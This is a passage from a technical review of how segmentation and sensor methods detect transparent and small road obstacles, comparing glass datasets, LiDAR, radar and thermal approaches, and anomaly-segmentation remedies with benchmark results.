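The main image collection is Trans10K, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Segmenting Transparent Objects in the Wild*. It contains 10,428 photographs, 4,428 of them for testing, with two classes: movable "things", such as bottles, and fixed "stuff", such as windows and glass walls. The team labelled only highly transparent objects and ignored semi-transparent ones, so Trans10K scores don't measure how well a model segments a polythene sheet. *Segmenting Transparent Object in the Wild with Transformer* (2021) divides the objects into 11 finer categories, including cup, jar and eyeglass.

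Xie and colleagues also built a model called TransLab, based on the observation that transparent objects tend to have high contrast at their edges, whatever appears inside them. One branch of the network predicts the object's outline as a band 8 pixels thick. The other segments the object and gives extra weight to features along that band. On the harder test images, a standard network reached a mean IoU of 69.0 percent. Training it to also predict outlines raised this to 70.3 percent, and feeding the outlines back in at three levels of the network raised it to 72.1 percent.

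GDNet, by Mei and colleagues, uses context to find glass. People often recognise a glass door from the wall and floor around it, so the network compares distant parts of the image. To limit computation, it uses pairs of long, thin filters, one vertical and one horizontal. The largest filter has 9 sampling points spaced 4 grid cells apart, so it spans 33 cells. Smaller filters run in parallel to detect smaller panes. On GDD, the team's own dataset, these filters raised IoU from 84.9 to 87.6 percent, and a boundary module added another 0.2 points.

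Both gains are small compared with what the plain networks already achieved after training on labelled glass. Most of the ability to detect glass seems to come from those labelled examples, which an anomaly detector doesn't have for an unknown object.

The datasets give little information about how object size affects segmentation. TransLab's IoU is 90.9 percent on things and 84.4 percent on stuff, and 16 of the 20 other networks tested also did better on things. But a "small" bottle may fill much of a photograph, and Mei and colleagues point out that cups and wine glasses have typical shapes that existing methods can recognise. Most glass regions in GDD cover between 20 and 80 percent of the image. Even 20 percent of GDNet's 416 by 416 input is about 34,600 pixels, while the objects in the S2M images probably covered a few hundred at most.

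Trans10K does not isolate the effect of transparency. TransLab's mean IoU falls from 92.2 percent on easy images to 72.1 percent on hard ones, but "hard" can mean very clear glass, an irregular shape, several objects at once or heavy occlusion. Xie and colleagues do show failures on very clear objects, but also cases where strong reflections lead to a wrong class.

Reflections can also cause models to detect glass where there is none. When Weerakoon and colleagues ran TransLab and GDNet on images from a small wheeled robot, both often labelled empty space as glass, mostly around bright lights and shiny surfaces. TransLab also classified an open glass door as closed, and the robot stopped in front of it. A wet road in low sun has many such reflections. GDNet can also fail when there is too little context inside and around the glass, and a clear sheet on a motorway would lack the frame and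 walls that help indoors.

### Glass as a known class

Once a network has a glass class, a pane of glass is no longer an anomaly, and finding it is ordinary segmentation. Adding that class could give useful protection against fallen windowpanes. However, the success of TransLab and GDNet does not show that a network without a glass class would give an unfamiliar see-through object a high anomaly score.

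Anomaly segmentation may miss a clear acrylic panel on the road. Asphalt seen through the panel still looks like asphalt, so the logit for "road" may stay high. According to *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025), current methods miss some of an anomaly's pixels, particularly when the anomaly partly resembles a known class. A clear panel resembles the road almost everywhere except at its edges.

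SAM offers a partial test, because it has no glass class. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Meets Glass*, had SAM outline everything in each image and kept the outline that best matched the labelled glass. Even with this help, SAM reached an IoU of 48.5 percent on GDD. Mei and colleagues got 40.8 percent on the same collection with a fixed mask of where glass usually appears. SAM tended to outline the objects behind the glass instead of the glass.

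SAM did much better on one collection of mirror photographs, where its IoU was 64.8 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the best specialised model. Han and colleagues note that these photographs were mostly taken from farther away and show the mirrors' boundaries more clearly.

*Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect* (2023) reports better results for SAM. On the relabelled Trans10K images, SAM located transparent objects well and mainly lost fine detail. It often failed on camouflaged objects. The transparent-object result may differ from Han's because Trans10K has many bottles and cups, while GDD consists mostly of large panes. The failures on camouflage suggest that a see-through object with glints and a hard edge can be easier to find than an opaque one that matches its background.

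These results matter for S2M, UGainS and SAFe, which all use a version of SAM to draw outlines. Even if an anomaly map responded to a pane, SAM might outline something behind it. A box around the pane could help, but Han and colleagues didn't test that.

### Why depth sensors miss glass

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A time-of-flight camera does much the same with infrared light over a whole image. Both need light to come back from the surface, but over 90 percent of it passes through a transparent object, according to Weerakoon and colleagues. The light that smooth glass reflects mostly bounces away from the sensor unless the beam hits at a right angle. The sensor therefore measures the distance to whatever is behind the pane, or records nothing. Stereo cameras also tend to measure the background, because they locate surfaces by matching visible detail and clean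 glass has almost none.

*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a 280-gram drone that detects glass from the little light that returns to its time-of-flight sensor. In the sensor's image, glass can appear as a small bright spot, where the light hit at a right angle, surrounded by a hole in the depth data. The drone looks for this pattern, uses an ultrasonic sensor to exclude objects farther away, and fills the hole with the distance of the spot.

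When the drone approached a glass pane head-on with nothing behind it, recall was 96 percent. At an angle of 5 degrees, recall fell to 83.3 percent. With objects behind the glass, recall was 79.6 percent head-on and 41.3 percent at 5 degrees.

### LiDAR intensity

TOPGN applies the same principle to LiDAR. It divides the laser returns into three horizontal slices and adds up the intensities in each slice on a floor plan. An upright pane gives strong returns only in the middle slice, at scanner height, where the beams hit it squarely. Above and below, they hit at a slant and reflect away. If a cell of the floor plan is bright in the middle slice and much darker in the other two, the program marks it as glass. It then draws a short line across the beam there and treats the area beyond the line as blocked.

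Weerakoon and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.929 for TOPGN, compared with 0.627 for GDNet and 0.554 for TransLab. The comparison is uneven, because they scored TOPGN on floor plans and the other two on camera images. The driving trials are more useful. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or stopping for good, and each method had ten runs per setting:

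| Setting | TransLab | GDNet | TOPGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open and one closed glass door, strong backlight | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Indoors, reflective surfaces and several strong lights | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Outdoors in low light | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Curved acrylic obstacle | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Mirrors and clear PVC and acrylic sheets | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The last setting comes closest to loose plastic on a road. Neither camera model detected the clear PVC reliably, and the robot hit it. TOPGN did better, but it can miss sheets that are strongly tilted or look very thin from the scanner's position.

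If a film lies flat on the road 50 metres ahead, a beam from a scanner 1.8 metres up hits it at about 2 degrees to its surface, far from a right angle. A crumpled film might have a few folds that face the scanner.

### Radar combined with depth

Radar works better on glass because glass reflects radio waves more strongly than visible light. For a wave that hits a surface head-on, the reflected share of the power is

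$$R = \left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}-1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the relative permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Grover, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *GlassFormer*, give a value of 6 to 8 for glass at millimetre wavelengths. One surface then reflects about 18 to 23 percent, compared with about 4 percent of visible light.

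Their radar measures the distance to the strongest reflector in front of it but not the direction. The program compares this distance with a depth camera's reading at each pixel. If the camera has no reading, or measures something well beyond the radar distance, the pixel may belong to glass. A segmentation network then combines this rough mask with the colour image. The results below are mean IoU on the team's own recordings, which comprise 1,800 frames in all:

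| Method | Well lit | Low light |
|---|---|---|
| Rough radar and depth mask alone | 0.469 | 0.541 |
| Segmentation network, colour image only | 0.880 | 0.491 |
| GlassFormer, colour image with the mask | 0.882 | 0.590 |

The radar adds almost nothing in good light, because the camera cues already work. In low light, even the rough mask outperforms the colour-only network, and the combination outperforms both.

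The rough mask doesn't depend on recognising glass, because any surface that reflects radar but is transparent to the depth camera would produce the same disagreement, even if it were of an unknown kind. That makes the rule more relevant to anomaly detection than GlassFormer's final score, which comes from a network trained on labelled glass. But the rule needs a gap behind the surface. If a sheet lay flat on the road, the two sensors would measure practically the same distance.

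### Thermal imaging and polarisation

Glass blocks thermal radiation from the objects behind it, so a thermal camera can detect a pane that is invisible in an ordinary photograph, even without daylight. Weerakoon and colleagues report a mean IoU of only 0.215 for a method designed to combine colour and thermal images, but they ran its colour-only version, so the low score is not evidence against thermal imaging.

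Light reflected from a smooth surface is often polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and a polarisation camera can measure this. Hopkins and colleagues describe an earlier system in which LiDAR detected glass that the beam hit nearly square-on and a polarisation camera detected glass seen at a slant. This pairing may be useful for cars because a driver sees a sheet of glass on the road at a slant. Chen and colleagues caution that polarisation cameras are expensive and very sensitive to surrounding light.

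The robot papers discuss both sensors only as background and give no measured result for either, so their benefit on roads can't be compared with that of radar or LiDAR intensity.

### From a corridor to a road

The most obvious problem with using these systems on cars is their short range. TOPGN maps an area about 5 metres around the robot, and GlassFormer works to about 6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.43 seconds. The drone built by Chen and colleagues confirms a suspected pane by touching it gently, a method that would not work for a car.

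Some of these limits come from the equipment. The GlassFormer radar reaches 13 metres, and the depth camera sets the shorter range limit. The radar's beam is 40 degrees wide, so at 50 metres it would cover about 36 metres from side to side and couldn't show which lane an object was in. Radars made for cars resolve direction better, but Grover and colleagues didn't test one.

Plastic film is also a different material. Polyethylene has a relative permittivity of about 2.3, and a film is far thinner than the radar's 5-millimetre wavelength, so the reflections from its two faces nearly cancel. For a film of thickness $d$ and a wavelength $\lambda$, the reflected share is roughly

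$$R \approx \left(\frac{\pi d\,(\varepsilon-1)}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

A polyethylene film 0.1 millimetres thick reflects about 0.7 percent of the radar signal, and only if it faces the radar. Water or dirt on the film could raise that share considerably. Thin polyethylene also lets much thermal radiation through, so thermal cameras may largely lose the advantage they have with glass.

Camera models trained on glass may not transfer well to new scenes either. GDNet's IoU was 87.6 percent on its own test images. On the robot recordings, Weerakoon and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 50.2 percent, and Grover and colleagues measured 54.9 percent in good light. GDNet scored lower there even though the scenes contained ordinary doors, windows and walls. The measures differ slightly, however, and both teams were promoting rival methods. Road scenes are even less like GDNet's training photographs,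 which come from a collection that is 72 percent indoor.

### Separating transparency from size

*PicoSAM3* (2026), which describes a small segmentation model that runs inside a camera sensor, lists transparency and small size as separate causes of failure. With glass, water or mirrors, the model can't separate the object from a background of the same texture. With objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels in a 96 by 96 crop, its mask expands towards the full crop. The list doesn't show how much each property contributes when an object is both small and transparent. The model also segments an object in a crop and does not compute anomaly scores.

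None of the anomaly-segmentation papers discussed so far varies opacity or contrast while holding size fixed, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. A researcher could easily run the pasting test suggested earlier, using the same opaque objects at widths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels and at opacities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The blending should use light intensities instead of stored pixel values, and each object should appear at several positions relative to the network's grid. For each combination, the researcher would keep the full anomaly map and measure how far the object's scores lie from those of the surrounding road, because recording only hits and misses would not distinguish weak maps from diffuse ones.

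Small size alone would be enough to cause a miss if opaque objects lost their signal below a certain width, and transparency alone would be enough if 64-pixel objects lost theirs at low opacity. The experiment could also test the simplified mixing model from the earlier calculations. At stride 8, an opaque 4 by 4 pixel patch inside one cell and an 8 by 8 pixel patch that fills the cell at an opacity of 0.25 both have a share of 25 percent, so the model predicts the same score for both. A real network might respond more to the small patch because of its hard edge.

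As a control, pasting in a piece of asphalt from elsewhere on the road would show whether the editing itself raises the score. A second control, an opaque copy of each object recoloured to match the see-through version's average contrast, would separate the effect of transparency from that of low contrast. If the see-through version scored lower than the recoloured one, the likely reason would be the asphalt grain visible through it.

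Pasted images leave out reflections and refraction, so a second trial would need real objects. Researchers could place three objects of the same size in turn on the same spot of a closed road: a clear acrylic panel, a frame covered with white polythene and a board painted asphalt grey. They could photograph each from the same distances, all within a few minutes. Repeating this with dry and wet asphalt would show how much glare changes the result.

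## Trials of remedies that use a single camera image

Researchers paste objects into street scenes to train detectors as well as to test them, so more realistic pasting is one possible remedy. Other remedies change the network's features, use knowledge of the road, or group pixels into regions. A remedy may add signal, making an obstacle's scores differ from those of bare road where they didn't before, or it may only reshape the signal by filling in outlines, removing false alarms or moving thresholds. The distinction matters for small or see-through obstacles because reshaping can repair a diffuse score map but not a weak one.

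### Training on foreign objects

In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues tested outlier exposure while keeping the network design fixed. They built a segmentation network on DINOv2, a general image encoder that learned from photographs without labels, and it reached a mean IoU of 83 percent on Cityscapes. They then compared two simple scores with the entropy of the same kind of network after training on COCO objects:

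| Score | Obstacle track, AuPRC | Obstacle track, mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown, AuPRC | LostAndFound-NoKnown, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 42.73 | 15.04 | 36.87 | 30.37 |
| Maximum logit | 42.73 | 21.89 | 60.19 | 41.32 |
| Entropy after outlier training | 81.51 | 38.92 | 85.42 | 58.80 |

(The identical AuPRC of the first two scores on the Obstacle track may be a copying error, since their mean F1 values differ.)

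On LostAndFound-NoKnown, switching from entropy to maximum logit gains 23 points without retraining, so that part of the signal was already in the logits and entropy discarded it. Outlier training gains another 25 points over maximum logit, which is good evidence that it adds signal. But the comparison doesn't separate obstacles by size or transparency, so the gain could come mostly from large, solid ones.

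Outlier training also made the network about 2 points worse at segmenting familiar classes. In separate experiments, Shoeb and colleagues measured drops of 1.6 points with maximized entropy and 2.5 with RbA. They consider such drops highly undesirable because a car meets familiar objects far more often than unknown ones. A separate module, like the one in RPL, avoids this drop.

### Pasted objects of the right size

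A randomly pasted object often has the wrong size for its place in the scene. Suppose a level camera at height $C$ looks along a flat road, and an upright object of height $H$ stands $y$ rows below the horizon. Its height in the image should be

$$h = \frac{H}{C}\,y$$

With the camera 1.2 metres above the road, a 30 cm box should span a quarter of the vertical distance in the image from its base to the horizon. In LostAndFound images, the road 100 metres away appears about 28 rows below the horizon, so the box should be 7 pixels high there. A cut-out 200 pixels high at the same spot would represent an object more than 8 metres tall.

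Krzysztof Lis and colleagues have proposed scaling pasted objects by perspective, so that objects farther up the road are smaller. In principle, the network then trains on distant obstacles at the size they have in real images, only a few pixels high. Random pasting may rarely produce such examples, in which case the network is unlikely to learn to give a high anomaly score to a slight disturbance far up the road.

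### Painting objects into the scene

An image generator can paint an object directly into a street scene, with lighting that suits it. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, call their procedure POC. It has four steps:

1. A segmentation program that accepts text prompts finds the road, and the software picks a region of random size and position on it.
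2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaints the region from a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
3. The segmentation program outlines the new object. If it can't find one, the software discards the image.
4. The software blends the object into the original photograph with a soft-edged mask. This keeps nearby shadows and reflections but reverses unwanted changes elsewhere, for example to lane markings.

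The generator adjusts an object's size to some extent. It paints a bird smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region, although objects tend to fill the available space. POC doesn't calculate the correct size from the object's distance.

To compare painting with pasting, de Jorge and colleagues retrained three detectors on COCO cut-outs and on painted objects with the same class names. These are the AuPRC values for two of them:

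| Test set | Mask2Anomaly, pasted | Mask2Anomaly, painted | RPL, pasted | RPL, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 64.5 | 73.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |
| Obstacle track | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| Anomaly track | 94.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 68.0 |

The third detector, RbA, rose from 70.9 to 78.9 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. All three detectors improved by 8 to 11 points on the images that look most like Cityscapes, but RPL lost 10 points on the varied web photographs of the Anomaly track. The choice of objects explains most of that loss. When de Jorge and colleagues painted a different set of 25 kinds of object, including wild animals and rubbish bags, RPL scored 78.2 on the Anomaly track, almost the same as with pasted objects. A developer who doesn't know what will fall onto the road can't tell which set to use.

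Painting may work poorly for faint objects. The third step discards any object that the segmentation program fails to detect, which probably removes many tiny or see-through ones. The fourth step blurs the mask, which could make tiny objects fainter. If an object is 4 by 4 pixels and the blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels (an invented figure), the mask's value is only about 0.25 at the object's centre. The network would then train on an almost transparent object that is labelled as solid.

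### Training on see-through objects

A developer could produce such examples on purpose by giving the pasting mask an opacity between 0 and 1. The training procedures of S2M, RPL and POC don't include this setting, though someone may have tried it elsewhere. A developer could also prompt POC to paint a clear plastic sheet, but wouldn't control its opacity.

The objects can be too faint to be useful for training. In the earlier brightness example, an object with an opacity of 0.1 differs from the asphalt by 8 units, which may be less than the asphalt's own variation. If that object is still labelled an anomaly, the network can match the label only by giving ordinary asphalt higher anomaly scores too. A sensible training set would therefore leave out objects too faint to be told apart from the road. It would also include pasted patches of asphalt labelled as road, so that the network doesn't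 just learn to recognise traces of editing.

### Comparing features with familiar ones

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) argue in *PixOOD* that choosing training anomalies already assumes something about the form anomalies take. Their method uses no foreign objects in training for road scenes. It takes features from DINOv2, without retraining it, and models what familiar features look like.

DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. One average description per class would be too crude, because a car's wheel and its windscreen look nothing alike. PixOOD therefore learns up to 1,000 typical descriptions for each class. At first, each training patch pulls on many of them, with a weight that depends on the distance $d_k$ to each:

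$$w_k = \frac{e^{-d_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

During training, $\tau$ falls from 2 to 0.5, which gives the nearest description more of the weight. With two descriptions at distances of 1 and 2, the nearer one's weight rises from 0.62 to 0.88. If a description attracts too few patches, the program moves it to a new random position.

For a given class, PixOOD computes two values for a new patch: a logit from a small classifier and the distance to the nearest typical description. It then takes the ratio between how common this pair of values is among familiar patches and how common it would be under a very broad distribution that represents everything unknown. It converts this ratio into a score, where 0.99 means that only 1 percent of the familiar training patches look at least as unusual.

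PixOOD resizes a Cityscapes image to 1792 by 896 pixels, which gives 8,192 patches. If a third of them show road, a threshold of 0.99 would flag about 27 ordinary road patches in an image that resembles the training data.

Vojíř and colleagues tested the two measurements separately on three sets of road images. The classifier's maximum softmax probability reached a mean average precision of 73.93, the distance alone reached 81.10, and the full PixOOD method reached 94.80. The distances therefore contain information about unknown objects that the classifier's probabilities lack, and PixOOD gains this information without training on outliers.

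The 2026 journal version adds a second way to combine classes. The original method makes a separate decision for each class, so a developer can declare only road and sidewalk normal and flag everything else. The new "unified" version makes one decision for all classes. On whole images, it achieves a mean average precision of 76.75, compared with 55.21 for the best class-by-class setting. On the road alone, however, it reaches only 87.08, compared with 94.80. Treating only road and sidewalk as normal works better for finding obstacles, though it also flags ordinary cars.

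Vojíř and colleagues note that mask-based models completely miss some thin structures in ISSU's Indian street scenes, while methods that decide pixel by pixel can find them. Trained only on Cityscapes, the road-and-sidewalk version of PixOOD reached an average precision of 92.3 on single images and 84.3 on video images, against 76.1 and 37.9 for RbA with outlier exposure. These figures are for pixels on the road. PixOOD's F1 was still low for the smallest ISSU anomalies.

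The journal version also shows examples in which both versions of PixOOD perform poorly on small objects and overexposed areas. In one example, PixOOD marks a convertible's partly see-through roof as anomalous. Vojíř and colleagues list this as an error because cars are a familiar class, although Cityscapes has no such roof. The example suggests that see-through material can raise the anomaly score when it looks unlike the training images, but a clear panel on asphalt might look similar to them.

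### Finer features and larger images

A PixOOD patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original 2048 by 1024 image, so an object of 3 by 3 pixels fills only 3.5 percent of it. To get a finer map, Vojíř and colleagues interpolate between the descriptions of neighbouring patches before they compute the score:

| Feature enlargement in each direction | Mean average precision | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
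| None | 92.14 | 2.35 |
| 2 times | 94.20 | 1.75 |
| 5 times | 94.78 | 1.65 |
| 7 times | 94.80 | 1.64 |

Most of the gain comes from the first doubling. Processing an image of roughly 2000 by 1000 pixels takes about 4.7 seconds at sevenfold enlargement, compared with 1.2 seconds without it. This interpolation only reshapes the signal, as does upsampling a finished score map.

Another remedy is to enlarge the image before it enters the network. At twice the width and height, the 3 by 3 object becomes 6 by 6 pixels and fills 14 percent of a patch that fully contains it. Enlargement adds no detail that the camera didn't record, but less of the recorded detail is lost in the patch. The network then has four times as many patches to process. An encoder like DINOv2 also compares every patch with every other, and the number of comparisons grows sixteenfold.

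Cropping can limit the amount of computation. With the LostAndFound camera at a height of 1.2 metres, the road between 50 and 150 metres ahead occupies only the rows from 18 to 55 below the horizon. A full-width strip 128 rows high would leave room for obstacles and for some pitching of the car. Doubling the strip's width and height gives it about 1 million pixels, half as many as the whole image. If a network's computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, processing the strip as well as the whole image would increase computation by about 50 percent.

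These are calculations rather than trial results. A trial would also need to count false alarms, because enlarged asphalt looks coarser than it does in the training images, and a narrow strip leaves out some of the context that helps a network recognise road.

### Learning what the road looks like

Two older methods from the same Prague group reconstruct the road instead of the whole scene. As Shoeb and colleagues describe it, JSR-Net adds a module to a finished segmentation network and trains it to reproduce the appearance of road. Areas that it reproduces badly count as suspicious. DaCUP extends JSR-Net by handling several different road appearances better, using distances between features, and trying to fill in each suspicious area from its surroundings. If the filled-in version matches the photograph, DaCUP treats the area as a false alarm.

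DaCUP's extensions to JSR-Net make a large difference on unfamiliar roads. JSR-Net's AuPRC is 74.17 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose streets resemble the Cityscapes scenes, but only 28.09 on the Obstacle track. DaCUP scores 81.37 and 81.50 on the same two datasets. Both methods need the road's location. On whole images from Fishyscapes LostAndFound, Vojíř and colleagues report an average precision below 1 for each, because both methods treat everything that isn't road as anomalous.

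In principle, road reconstruction can add signal for an obstacle that the segmentation network confidently labels as road. But DaCUP's last check makes faint obstacles harder to detect. A see-through film on asphalt looks much like the asphalt around it, so a patch filled in from the surroundings may match it closely. The same could happen with an object of a few pixels. DaCUP's F1 of 0.2 for the smallest anomalies in ISSU's single images fits this explanation, but the published scores don't show which part of the method missed them. Its FPR95 on the ISSU road images is 100 percent, so more than 5 percent of the anomalous pixels must have had the lowest possible score.

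*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* uses the road mainly to remove false alarms outside it. It multiplies an existing anomaly map by a mask that is 1 on road and 0 everywhere else, after cleaning the mask by shrinking the road area and then growing it back. In this order, the two operations remove isolated specks of road but never fill a hole, although the paper claims that they fill small ones. If the network labels a small obstacle as something other than road, the obstacle is a hole in the mask, and the multiplication sets its score to zero. The next stage also uses the original anomaly map, so it may recover the score.

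### Looking for gaps in the road

Holes in the predicted road can also be evidence of an obstacle. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) starts from Maskomaly, which computes an anomaly map from a trained Mask2Former model without retraining it. Maskomaly gives a pixel a low score if one of the model's slots confidently assigns it to a known class, and a higher score if it belongs to one of four slots that tend to respond to anomalies.

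Yan and Elger found that one slot consistently outlines the road. They keep the pixels where its membership value is at least 0.5, trace the outline of that area and fill it in. Any part of the filled shape that the slot did not cover may contain an obstacle.

Cars and pedestrians also leave gaps. To filter these out, the software crops each gap from the image and passes the crop to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. If CLIP assigns more than 80 percent probability to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, the software treats the object as familiar. Otherwise it sets the gap's score to 0.99.

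On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, average precision rose from 17.20 with Maskomaly alone to 67.41, then to 75.01 after Yan and Elger added general prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". The general prompts probably helped because CLIP's probabilities add up to 1 over the prompts it receives. If those prompts name only known classes, CLIP has to divide all the probability for an unfamiliar object among them, but a general prompt can take some of it.

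The gain in average precision was much smaller on the 30 validation images of the Obstacle track, from 88.47 to 93.15. On the Anomaly track, average precision fell slightly, from 94.13 to 92.83. Yan and Elger's Fishyscapes result, which they call the best, is the best only among the methods in their table. In the comparison by Vojíř and colleagues, UNO with outlier exposure reaches 81.92 on the same benchmark.

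The method turns a moderate response into a very strong one. A crate with a road membership of 0.3 might score about 0.4 in Maskomaly's map, which is hard to distinguish from false alarms on walls and trees, and the gap check would raise that score to 0.99. If the road membership stays above 0.5, there is no gap to check. In the earlier mixing model, that happens whenever an object fills less than half of a grid cell. A see-through sheet with an opacity of 0.3 would never leave a gap in that model, whatever its size. The check may also miss an obstacle touching the kerb, because it leaves a notch in the road's outline instead of an enclosed hole.

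### Boxes with their own thresholds

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines an object detector with an existing anomaly map from RPL or RbA. The detector, Grounding DINO, can search for objects described in words. OoDDINO also gives it three maps derived from the segmentation, which show the predicted classes, the entropy, and a measure based on distances between softmax values. Because the detector also receives the photograph, it could draw a box around an obstacle that the anomaly map doesn't show. S2M's box detector, by contrast, receives only the anomaly map.

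A second network then chooses one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. Before that, the software rescales each anomaly score $I$ relative to the average $\mu$ of its own area, either inside or outside the boxes:

$$I_{\text{norm}} = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-(I-\mu)}} + 0.3$$

This formula keeps the order of the scores within each area. If an obstacle scores 0.2 above the average inside the boxes and the asphalt beside it scores 0.2 below, their scores become 0.575 and 0.525. A lower threshold inside the boxes can detect a faint obstacle, but if the obstacle and asphalt had the same original score, no threshold can separate them. The box would then show only the obstacle's approximate location.

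With RPL's map, average precision on Fishyscapes LostAndFound rose from 70.61 to 93.12. On the Obstacle track's test images, mean F1 rose from 56.6 to 86.5 with RPL's map and from 60.9 to 89.9 with RbA's. On the Anomaly track, mean F1 rose with both maps, but average precision fell from 90.9 to 85.6 with RbA's.

In an intermediate experiment, Liu and colleagues used the unmodified Grounding DINO and treated everything outside its boxes as normal. RPL's average precision on the Obstacle track fell from 96.91 to 77.12, which they attribute to missed and false detections. When they replaced this rule with separate thresholds for areas inside and outside the boxes, average precision rose to 97.10, because a strong anomaly score outside a box could still count.

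This is one of the few remedies with results by object size. On the Obstacle track, the full detector's mean average precision for boxes was 0.465 for small objects, 0.850 for medium ones and 0.870 for large ones. The version that received only the photograph and the predicted classes scored 0.420, 0.800 and 0.810. The extra maps help a little at every size, but the detector still does much worse on small objects. Liu and colleagues don't give the size limits in pixels or report results for see-through objects separately.

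OoDDINO needs about 13 times as many calculations per image as RPL, but measured speed falls only from 4.56 to 3.51 images per second. Liu and colleagues suggest that a car could run OoDDINO on selected frames only.

### Classifying whole segments

Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, don't start from an anomaly map. They prompt SAM with an evenly spaced grid of points and collect the segments it outlines on the road. SAM's internal features describe each segment with 2,048 numbers. The software compares these with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 examples of obstacles, all from a test vehicle's recordings:

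$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average similarity to the 5 nearest obstacle examples}}{\text{average similarity to the 5 nearest free-road examples}}$$

A segment counts as an obstacle if the ratio is at least 1, so the developer doesn't have to tune a threshold on the test data. However, the obstacle examples come from real roads, so better training data may explain part of the advantage over methods trained on COCO objects.

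The survey lists this method as LR, with a mean F1 of 72.60 but an FPR95 of 100 percent on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The F1 is about 11 points above that of the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, and on average 95.9 percent of a predicted obstacle's area belongs to a real obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues confirm that missing segments cause the poor FPR95. SAM produces no separate segment for more than 5 percent of the obstacles, and the software counts those as free road by default.

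The method therefore works well only on obstacles that SAM outlines. The map is weak across the others, even if SAM's features contain some trace of them.

The other published scores allow an estimate of how much is missing. FPR95 counts pixels, so more than 5 percent of the obstacle pixels must have the lowest score. Such pixels add almost nothing to average precision, which is 83.70, so they can make up at most about 16 percent of the obstacle pixels. The share of obstacles missed may be much larger. With no false detections, an F1 of 72.60 would mean that about 57 percent of the obstacles were matched, and a few false detections would raise that slightly. Some of the remaining 40 percent or so were outlined poorly, and others not at all. If the missed obstacles are small, that would explain why they make up so few of the pixels.

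Shoeb and colleagues trace the misses to small objects that lie between the grid points that prompt SAM. If the points were 32 pixels apart, a 10-by-10-pixel object would contain one only about 10 percent of the time. Halving the spacing would raise that to 39 percent, but SAM would have to process four times as many prompts. They also consider prompting only where another model is uncertain, but SAM would then miss the objects that model misses.

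A simple change would be to keep an ordinary pixel-level score wherever SAM finds no separate object, instead of assuming the road there is clear. Obstacles without a segment would then keep any signal they have in the pixel-level map, but some of the false alarms that the segments had removed would return.

### What the gains cost in false alarms

In the DINOv2 comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training reduced false alarms as well as raising AuPRC. Compared with plain entropy, FPR95 fell from 4.27 to 0.99 percent on the Obstacle track and from 14.86 to 1.15 percent on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Several other remedies have results on the same validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. The last column converts the final FPR95 into pixels, with 81 percent of each 2048 by 1024 image evaluated:

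| Remedy | Detector | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | Wrongly marked pixels per image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted instead of pasted training objects | Mask2Anomaly | 13.1 | 9.2 | 156,000 |
| Painted instead of pasted training objects | RPL | 3.2 | 1.6 | 27,000 |
| Painted instead of pasted training objects | RbA | 8.7 | 3.3 | 56,000 |
| Road gaps checked with CLIP | Maskomaly | 35.72 | 11.20 | 190,000 |
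| OoDDINO | RPL | 2.52 | 0.06 | 1,000 |

Every remedy in the table reduces false alarms, but most still leave far too many for use in a car. Even 27,000 falsely flagged pixels would fill a square more than 160 pixels wide. A developer would have to raise the threshold and accept catching less than 95 percent of the anomalous pixels.

Adding the general prompts raises the road-gap method's average precision by almost 8 points but leaves its FPR95 at 11.20. This suggests that the hardest obstacle pixels lie outside the gaps, where CLIP's output has no effect.

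OoDDINO's false-alarm rate looks excellent, but it doesn't measure performance on the last 5 percent of anomalous pixels. OoDDINO also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which includes those pixels. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one. It barely changed, from 99.39 percent with RPL to 99.42 percent with OoDDINO.

If both measures cover the same pixels, the highest-scoring 95 percent of OoDDINO's anomalous pixels can account for only a tenth of the remaining 0.58 percent. On average, 10 to 12 percent of all ordinary pixels must then score higher than an anomalous pixel in the last 5 percent. With RPL alone, that average was at most about 12 percent. OoDDINO therefore greatly improved the ranking of anomalous pixels that RPL already scored fairly well, but these figures provide no evidence that it helped with the hardest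 ones.

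## Trials of remedies that add video, depth or LiDAR

The obstacle pixels that OoDDINO still ranked below many ordinary ones may hold too little signal for any single-image method. But a car's camera takes many pictures per second, and a second camera or a LiDAR scanner can measure distance, so an obstacle that looks like asphalt may stand out by its height above the road.

### What averaging over frames can gain

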